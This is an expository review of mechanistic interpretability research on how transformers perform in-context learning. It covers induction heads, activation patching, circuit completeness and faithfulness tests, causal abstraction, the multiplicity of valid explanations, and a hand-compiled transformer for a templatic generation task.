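# Complete mechanistic explanations of how transformers infer hidden structure in context

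## In-context learning, hidden structure and the parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. "A physicist" would also be true, and only the two earlier lines, neither of which states the rule, favour a nationality.

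A full explanation of why the network predicts "Polish" would have to show how the network's vectors come to represent the fact that each line pairs a name with a nationality, and where that information sits when the network reaches the last "was". It would also have to show how the network combines this information with what it has stored about Marie Curie, and how the result makes "Polish" more likely than "French" or "Indian". Mechanistic interpretability attempts this kind of explanation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the work uses networks far smaller than GPT-3 and artificial prompts, where the researchers know the rule because they wrote it.

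In-context learning means adapting to a task from the prompt alone, while the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of measuring it. One is to put a few solved examples in the prompt and score the next answer. The other is to track how much prediction improves along a text. For this they used the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term to any sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. This broader definition is useful here because many of the cleanest experiments use one unbroken sequence without separate questions and answers.

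### Structure in the weights and structure in the prompt

Hidden structure, also called latent structure, is a variable that governs the data in the prompt but never appears there. Xie and colleagues made this precise with artificial documents. They generated each document by first drawing a "concept", which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This model moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. So a document has a hidden concept that stays the same throughout and a hidden state that can change at every token.

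Inferring a state can be very different from inferring a concept. If every training sequence came from the same hidden Markov model, the network could learn the transition probabilities during training and store them in its weights. At run time, it would only have to infer a probability distribution over the current state, called a belief state. If the source instead draws new transition probabilities for every sequence, the weights cannot store them in advance, and the network has to estimate them from the prompt.

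In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a different Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each chain had a new transition matrix (the table of those probabilities), so the network had to infer the matrix from the sequence. They contrast this with a task by Bietti and colleagues, where all sequences share one chain, but after certain trigger tokens the next token follows a rule particular to the sequence. A network doing that task needs the shared statistics from its weights and the local rule from the prompt. When a network is trained on a single fixed process, a belief state is evidence only that it infers the current position within a structure already learned in training.

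### The Bayes-optimal prediction

If the range of possible hidden structures and their prior probabilities are known, probability theory fixes the best possible prediction. It is the average of what each structure predicts, weighted by how probable that structure is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{s} p(\text{next}\mid s,\text{prompt})\;p(s\mid\text{prompt})$$

For structures that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

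In a simple example, source A repeats the last token with probability 0.9, source B repeats it with probability 0.5, and a prompt is equally likely to come from either. The probability of three repeats in a row is 0.9³ = 0.729 under A and 0.5³ = 0.125 under B. After three repeats, the probability that the source is A is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.854, and the probability of a fourth repeat is 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If the fourth token breaks the run, the probability of A drops to about 0.54 and the probability of a repeat on the next step drops to about 0.72. The rates 0.9 and 0.5 are the same in every prompt, so a trained network could store them in its weights, but it has to infer the source from the prompt.

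More than one computation yields 0.84. The odds of A over B are the product of a factor of 1.8 for each repeat and 0.2 for each break, so a network could keep a running total of log-odds and convert it at the end. It could also count repeats and breaks and look up the answer in a stored table. The two networks would agree on every prompt the table covered but would need different explanations. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes language models' outputs with this same kind of average, but allows that a model might arrive at it without weighting anything internally.

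The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' proof that, as examples accumulate in the prompt, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero and the prediction approaches the best one available. Such prompts are odd, since biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the proof requires the right concept to be distinguishable enough from the others to outweigh that oddness. The proof also assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and it does not cover layers or attention. In their experiments, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes tokens one after another, both learned in context from the same synthetic data, so the behaviour alone evidently does not reveal the mechanism.

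Sometimes the exact average is intractable. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies one such case, in which each token in a sequence depends on one of several earlier positions. Finding the single most probable structure would not solve the problem, because the prediction from that structure generally differs from the average over all of them. The paper uses an iterative approximation instead. A network performing such a task may also be approximating the average, and the explanation then has to identify the algorithm it uses.

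### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the network as a vector. Every layer then adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

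where *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *f* the output of its MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Addition makes the stream convenient to analyse. Researchers can split a logit into the amounts that each component contributed, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside.

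Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices, which give a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *i* puts on an earlier position *j*, or on itself, is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

with *d* the length of the key vectors. The head adds up the values with these weights, multiplies the total by an output matrix and writes the result into the stream at position *i*. With only two positions available and scores of 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.88 and 0.12. Larger scores push the split towards 1 and 0, so a head can approximate a lookup as closely as its weights allow without ever quite performing one. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what arrives,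 and Elhage and colleagues analyse these two circuits separately.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. Attention-only models are common in this literature for the same reason, and a complete explanation of one does not necessarily apply to a model with MLPs.

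Every layer reads from the same stream, so a later head can build its queries, keys or values from what an earlier head wrote there. This is called composition. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, composition seemed to serve mainly to build induction heads.

### The two-layer induction head

An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. If a sequence contains "a b" and ends in "a", the head raises the probability that "b" comes next. The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

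1. In the first layer, a previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the position just before its own and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "b" now holds two facts, that the token here is "b" and that the token before it was "a".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "a" from the current token, and forms its keys from the copied identities. The query for "a" therefore matches the position of "b", since "a" is the token recorded there as the predecessor.
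3. The value at that position carries the identity of "b", and the head's output raises the logit of "b".

This mechanism needs at least two layers, because keys in the first layer come from the raw tokens, before any head has recorded what preceded them. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence.

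When "a" has occurred several times, the second head divides its weight evenly among the positions that followed it. Its output is then an estimate of a transition probability, which *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) writes out as a ratio of counts:

$$\hat p(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ then } b \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of earlier occurrences of } a}$$

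If "a" has been followed by "b" three times and by "c" once, the estimate is 0.75 for "b" and 0.25 for "c". Edelman and colleagues give explicit weights for a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that computes this estimate. Each position has three blocks of numbers, one for its own token, one for the previous token and one for the output. The result approaches the exact ratio as a scale factor on the attention scores goes to infinity.

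When all transition matrices are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes-optimal estimate adds one to the count for every possible next token before taking the ratio. With three tokens in the vocabulary, the example gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 3), about 0.57, instead of the raw ratio of 0.75. The difference shrinks as the prompt grows, but on short prompts it is large enough to distinguish a network that only counts from one that also uses the prior.

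In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which the next token depends on the last several tokens. They argue that the counting formula is a limiting case, accurate when attention is very sharp. At finite attention scale, the same two-layer circuit also gives some weight to partial matches, with exponentially more weight for greater overlap. A special token at the start of the sequence can supply the extra counts, because the head can always put a fixed amount of attention on it. Trained models used both partial matches and the start token, and with the start token they matched the Bayes-optimal predictor when the rows of the transition table were independent.

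Induction heads are much harder to trace through the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. They propose that these heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones, where it rests partly on the heads forming at the same point in training as in-context learning improves. A head that passes the behavioural test may also do other things that the test would not detect.

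### Ablation and activation patching

Causal evidence of this sort comes from intervening on the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with an average. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of the previous-token head with its average over many prompts. Every position then has the same key for the induction head, so the induction head's attention spreads evenly over the context and its estimate for "b" falls from 0.75 to the fraction of the context that is "b". The drop shows that the prediction depended on the previous-token head, for these prompts and this replacement, but doesn't show what that head computes.

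The replacement value matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that setting an output to zero is arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Replacing an output with its average can also mislead. Rai and colleagues repeat an example in which a component's natural outputs lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which the component never produces.

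Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher saves the activations from the France prompt, then runs the Italy prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to restore the French answer. Copying in the opposite direction, from the Italy run into the France run, tests whether the activation was necessary for "Paris". Because both tests detect only the effects of what differs between the prompts, they don't find the components that handle English or the request for a capital, which both prompts share.

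A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If an output requires both of two components, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting one leaves it intact. Backup heads in real models are something like this second case, since they take over when a researcher disables the usual head. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model, in which patching any one of several components flips the decision but ablating any one of them does not. A component may therefore be part of the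 mechanism even if ablating it changes nothing, and researchers need separate tests of whether a proposed set of components is complete.

A successful patch can also mislead, because the patched vector may be one that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a point √2 · *r* from the centre, outside the disc. They found such departures with three widely used intervention methods. A departure is harmless to a claim about the network's overall computation when moving the vector in that direction has no effect on later layers. It undermines the claim when it activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce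 the answer the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a disagreement between Makelov and colleagues, who showed that a patch can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and Wu and colleagues, who questioned how common this is in practice. The paper contributes a set of interventions already known to be misleading or sound, on which researchers can score methods for telling the two apart.

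## What a complete mechanistic explanation is taken to require

Even if every ablation and patch in a study is sound, the researcher still has to decide when the explanation is complete. Researchers in this field use "complete" in at least four senses, and an explanation can meet one while falling far short of another.

An explanation of the two-layer induction head could name every component the behaviour depends on, namely the previous-token head and the induction head. It could state every step of the algorithm and where it happens, with the first layer copying the previous token's identity and the second matching it against the current token. It could account for every weight, including those that leave attention slightly short of perfectly sharp. It could also say why training produced this mechanism and not some other way of predicting the next token. A list of the two heads would be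 enough for a reader who only wanted the components, but it would leave the algorithm, the weights and the effect of training unexplained.

### Testing a list of components

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) devised tests for whether a circuit contains the right components. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The whole model scored 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

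The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from both occurrences. The name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to, which is usually "Mary". To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

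Let F(M) be the average score of the full model M, and F(C) the average score of the circuit C run in this way. Faithfulness requires the difference between them to be small:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

In GPT-2 small the difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full score. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the scores should still be close after the researcher removes K from both:

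$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

Minimality guards against padding. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Suppose two heads, A and B, both supply the right answer, and the model scores 3 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise. A circuit containing only A scores 3, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 3. Because the scores differ by 3, the circuit fails the completeness test. A circuit with both heads passes, whichever set of heads K is removed from both the circuit and the model. It also passes the minimality test, which requires each head to affect the circuit's score for at least one choice of K. Removing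 A from the intact circuit changes nothing, but removing it when B is already gone lowers the score from 3 to 0.

If the two heads added 1.5 each, the faithfulness test would reveal the omission, because a circuit with only A would score 1.5 out of 3. The completeness test matters when one component can compensate for another, as happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The backups do not normally do this copying, so they belong in the explanation only if it should cover what the model would do after damage as well as what it normally does. Using the completeness test assumes that the explanation should cover both.

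Checking every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so they tested only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score. The sets it found usually mixed heads of different kinds and had no obvious interpretation. They also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favored the simpler circuit. But even random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. All 26 heads in the full circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed little more than 1% of the full score.

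The tests apply only to what the researchers chose to vary. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs and layer normalisation in place in every comparison. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are at best a complete list of the attention heads involved. They also tested a narrow range of sentences. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%, and they say they do not fully understand the mechanism on such prompts.

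Some papers from 2026 use "completeness" for a different quantity, the drop in performance when the circuit is removed from the model, F(M) − F(M∖C). This is roughly the earlier test with K set only to the whole circuit, and it is easier to pass. Suppose the example had a third head, D, and both A and B depended on its output. A circuit of A and D would be faithful, and removing both heads would take the model's score to 0 because B cannot work without D. The circuit would therefore count as complete by this measure even though it omits B. Removing only A would reveal the omission, as before.

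### Matching an algorithm to the network

A list of heads, however well tested, does not explain what the heads compute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations at each layer, so that the stages of the explanation are "locatable" in the network.

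In the earlier example of two sources that repeat the last token at different rates, a network that keeps a running total of log-odds should have the value ln(0.729/0.125), about 1.76, somewhere in its residual stream after three repeats. A network that counts repeats and looks up the answer should have a count of three there. An explanation that attributed one network's algorithm to the other would match its behaviour but be wrong about the mechanism.

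A step of an algorithm need not occupy exactly one layer, so the researcher has to propose a mapping from parts of the network to variables of the algorithm and then test it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a mapping holds. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing something in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict exactly what the network will output after the patch.

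Consider a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A researcher proposes that the network first computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. The researcher also proposes that one particular neuron holds the value of AND. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a source input, (1, 0), where AND is 0, and saves that neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 1), and overwrites the neuron's activation with the saved one. In the proposed algorithm, OR is still 1 but AND is now 0, so the output should be 1, even though the correct XOR of (1, 1) is 0. The result supports the proposal only if the network outputs 1.

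Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, adapt a measure from Geiger and colleagues for how well a mapping does on this test. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the swap:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{algorithm}(b,s)=\text{network}(b,s)\right]$$

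Here *b* is the base, *s* the source and *N* the number of possible inputs, so XOR has 16 pairs.

Perfect accuracy covers only the variables that the researcher put into the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction is stricter, since it requires a counterpart in the algorithm for every state of the network and a causal justification for leaving out any component. In larger networks, researchers cannot try every pair of inputs, so they sample pairs, and they may use gradient descent to search for the part of the network that best fits an algorithm. No systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try.

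### Gaps, placeholders and sketches

Philosophers of science had a standard of this kind before anyone applied it to neural networks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) draws on the "new mechanists", who hold that explaining why something happens means identifying the parts and activities that produce it. One of them, Craver, requires a complete explanation to include every causally relevant part and operation "without gaps or placeholders". Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require a continuous causal chain with no unexplained steps. The explanation of the GPT-2 circuit fails this standard because it leaves out what the MLPs do, even though they matter to the task.

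Rabiza replies that a "mechanism sketch" is often enough. This is Piccinini and Craver's term for a functional description that deliberately omits some structural details. Someone who wants to understand or improve a network's algorithm can usually ignore the physical chips it runs on. This is convincing, but the details that Rabiza allows a sketch to omit concern the physical machine, not attention heads or MLPs, so the argument does not justify an explanation that skips part of the network. Mechanists also accept that every explanation stops at parts that the discipline regards as unproblematic. In transformer research, an explanation can reasonably stop at matrix multiplication and softmax, but not at an MLP whose function is unknown.

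How much detail is enough also depends on the purpose. Steering a model roughly requires less detail than guaranteeing its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's remark that researchers can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that the choice of how to measure precision is open. For example, the counting formula for the induction head ignores the weight that D'Angelo and colleagues found on partial matches. This omission doesn't matter at a coarse precision, but it is an obvious gap at a finer one. A claim of completeness therefore means little without a stated precision.

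Building a network from the explanation can also expose gaps. Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a blank network by hand and reproduced the curve detectors of an image classifier.

### Accounting for the weights and for training

The file that stores a network specifies every weight, and running the network reproduces every output exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as the field's peculiar starting point, since researchers know a network perfectly at the level of matrix multiplication and still do not understand it. An account of every weight is therefore only worth having if it is much shorter than the list of weights. Researchers have proposed proof length and surprise accounting as ways to measure how much such an account leaves unexplained. Some remainder is probably unavoidable, because a maximally precise explanation would have to reproduce a lot of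 noise along with the algorithm.

Why training produced a mechanism is a separate question, and studies of circuits often only guess at the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that GPT-2 small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random and so favours networks with spare parts.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives a fuller account of redundancy in a simpler case. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53. The networks represent numbers as rotations and can use 26 different frequencies, though any one would be enough in principle. After the networks had learned the task, the part of the activation space they used for it grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 as they used more frequencies. This happened even though training included weight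 decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that might be expected to keep the solution simple. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the part of the space they used stayed compact.

Arithmetic explains the growth. Suppose that all frequencies help equally and a correct answer requires a total contribution of 1. One frequency at strength 1 costs 1² = 1. Two frequencies at strength 0.5 cost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and all 26 together cost only 1/26, or about 0.04. In general, training with weight decay approximately solves

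$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_k\alpha_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k\ge\delta$$

where α*ₖ* is the strength of frequency *k*, ψ*ₖ* is how much it helps per unit of strength, and δ is the margin that a correct answer requires. At the minimum every α*ₖ* is proportional to ψ*ₖ*, so no frequency drops out. The derivation assumes that the frequencies use nearly separate directions in the weights, and overlap between them reduces the effect. The same theory implies that the delay between memorising the training examples and generalising should be inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. The fitted exponent was −0.95, against a predicted −1.

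Researchers can also use this account to predict where to find redundancy, which they could not do from a list of components. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable during the extra training, while the number that Schiffman had to remove to destroy performance grew a great deal. A circuit covering only a few of the frequencies could therefore be faithful but badly incomplete.

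### When several explanations pass

Talk of completing the explanation suggests that there is only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which research can approach. Even if they are right, the tests in use might not identify it. Méloux and colleagues tried the tests on networks small enough to search exhaustively, and the tests did not come close to singling out one explanation.

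Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. First they ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings. Then they worked in the opposite direction, taking only two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm. In total they had about 45,700 explanations of the same network. Most were incompatible with each other, because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

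A circuit from another of their XOR networks has 24 labellings. In half of them, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer can then count either as the negation of the NAND neuron or as the NOR of both neurons. These two gates differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. A researcher could force it with a patch, but that would put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and Grant and colleagues showed that such states can produce misleading results. Other labellings differ in the threshold that separates activations counted as 0 from those counted as 1.

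When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

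The totals overstate part of the problem, because Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that reproduced the right outputs by itself, which is a test of faithfulness. By that rule two redundant heads would count as two perfect circuits, whereas the completeness test of Wang and colleagues would reject a circuit that had only one of them. Adding that test might well reduce the number of circuits below 85, but it would not help with the many labellings of a single circuit, or with two algorithms that both match the same network under interchange interventions. An MLP that computes one logic gate is also very different from a transformer that infers a rule from its prompt. The drop in numbers with more gates is weak evidence that richer tasks allow fewer rival explanations, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger models has to show why it would.

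*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a published case of such a conflict, in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues analysed the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model that both looked valid. It proposes choosing between rivals mainly by simplicity, by success on new data, and by how hard the explanation is to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its log-accuracy minus its complexity, so it cannot easily be adjusted to fit whatever the next experiment finds. These criteria are sensible, but they may not do much to decide between rivals. Simplicity can mean the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank two rivals differently. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the sparsest circuits still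 left more than one candidate.

### Replies to the uniqueness objection

Having several explanations may not be a problem if each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously and compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Wu and colleagues similarly argued, in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues over dormant pathways, that their explanation still met the goals of prediction and control.

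This position is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but the comparison with mechanics is rather generous. The two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, while two accounts of a network may match only on the inputs that someone has tried. Accepting the position also means giving up the aim of accounting for every internal step, since an explanation with missing steps can still predict correctly.

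*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Testing whether two networks share an interpretation does not require writing the interpretation down. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then compares internal representations. If the networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second as to its own original. The score is 1 when similarity cannot distinguish the two networks and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

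They checked the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They hand-coded six algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Sorting networks averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with counting networks, so the score also reflected similarity between related algorithms. On the task with Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits.

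A definition like this can remove disagreements that are only about notation, but it does not resolve the XOR case. Two algorithms that both fit one network are equivalent only if they fit all the same networks. If they are not equivalent, the definition does not determine which one the network runs. For pretrained models, the method also starts from a known circuit, because the researcher has to know which components are safe to alter. An incomplete circuit could make the comparison unreliable.

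Another approach is to look for what rival circuits have in common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search on a copying task, in which a Pythia model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again and should produce D. They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran the search three times for each of five models under each of five frequency conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats of the same search, but they appeared to compute the same thing. Connections found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

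Finding no difference could just mean that the tests were too insensitive to detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the circuits could still differ in those ways. When measuring faithfulness, many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections in the circuit, instead of only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look faithful because of connections that are not part of the explanation.

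Schiffman applies the same idea to separate training runs. Three one-layer transformers learned the same four-state Markov chain from different random starting points, and their final weights had almost nothing in common. Schiffman searched each network's 64-dimensional activations for directions that both varied a lot and strongly affected the output, and found a three-dimensional core in each. Keeping only the core preserved performance, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions but carried almost the same information, with correlations of about 0.99 after a linear change of coordinates. Each core also changed from one token to the next in a way that matched the chain. The eigenvalues of this change, which describe how a linear system evolves, were close to those of the chain's transition matrix, apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every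 such matrix has. Since the chain was always the same, these networks could store it in their weights and only had to track its current state.

A structure that recurs in every run is better evidence about how transformers solve a task than a circuit found in one run, but looking only for shared structure leaves out details of the individual networks. Finding a three-dimensional core with the right eigenvalues does not show how attention and the MLP produce it. In the modular addition networks, every run settled on rotations, but the frequencies differed between runs. A complete explanation of one of these networks still has to identify the frequencies it uses.

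## A transformer built by hand to infer hidden syntax

One way to avoid rival explanations is to write the explanation first and build the network from it. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that infers an unstated template from a single example and applies it to new words. They then compiled the program into the weights of a modified transformer, without any training. They presented the result at NeurIPS in 2025 as a "100% mechanistically-explainable transformer", under the title *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*.

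The work responds to an argument, made by Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988 and later by Marcus, that neural networks are badly suited to manipulating symbols by rules that hold for any value of their variables. Language models now do this with some success, and Smolensky and colleagues wanted to find out how any neural network could. They put off the harder questions of how trained models do it and how training leads to it.

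### The templatic generation task

Each prompt contains one solved example and one new question. In the example, the question is "the program was translated by a compiler" and the answer is "translated ( a compiler , the program )". The new question is "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", and the network should produce "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )". The hidden structure is a template:

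*x* was *V* by *y* → *V* ( *y* , *x* )

The prompt contains only words and two reserved symbols, one at the start of every question and one at the start of every answer. Nothing in it specifies this template or marks which words belong to it.

In the formal definition, a question or answer is a sequence of fields. Each field is either a delimiter, such as "was", which stays the same in the example and the new question, or a slot, such as *x*, which holds a phrase of any length that changes between the two. An answer can reorder the slots, leave some out and add fixed text not in the question, such as the brackets here. Two restrictions make the task easier. No symbol may occur twice in the same question or the same answer, and a slot may not hold the same phrase in the new question as in the example. The grammar that generates the test prompts also prevents the slot phrases in the example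 from sharing any symbol with those in the new question.

Under these rules, a single example determines the right answer. The Bayes-optimal predictor would therefore put all its probability on one token at every step, and a network doing the task doesn't need to weigh templates against each other. The network can store the general rules about templates in its weights, but it has to get the particular template from the prompt.

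Most of the test prompts use random two-letter strings instead of English. A model that sees one example of "twice x" becoming "x x" and continues correctly may be relying on the English meaning of "twice". Smolensky and colleagues wanted a network that would behave exactly the same if "thrice" replaced "twice". In one of their prompts, "oy xf kq be '? jp" becomes "jp =", and the new question is "jf ty zu np '? cx". The answer is "cx =", because the template drops the first slot, keeps the second and adds an equals sign.

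### Productions

Smolensky and colleagues describe their system at three levels, following a scheme by the cognitive scientist David Marr. The top level is the task, the middle level is a symbolic program that performs the task, and the bottom level is the network that runs the program.

The program is a list of productions, which are rules with a condition and an action. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet a production's condition, its action may change the workspace. Emil Post studied rules of this kind in the 1940s, and several theories of human cognition use them. The production-system language here, PSL, is deliberately weak. Its conditions can only compare the values of variables, and its actions can only write values into variables. Anything more complicated requires many productions working together.

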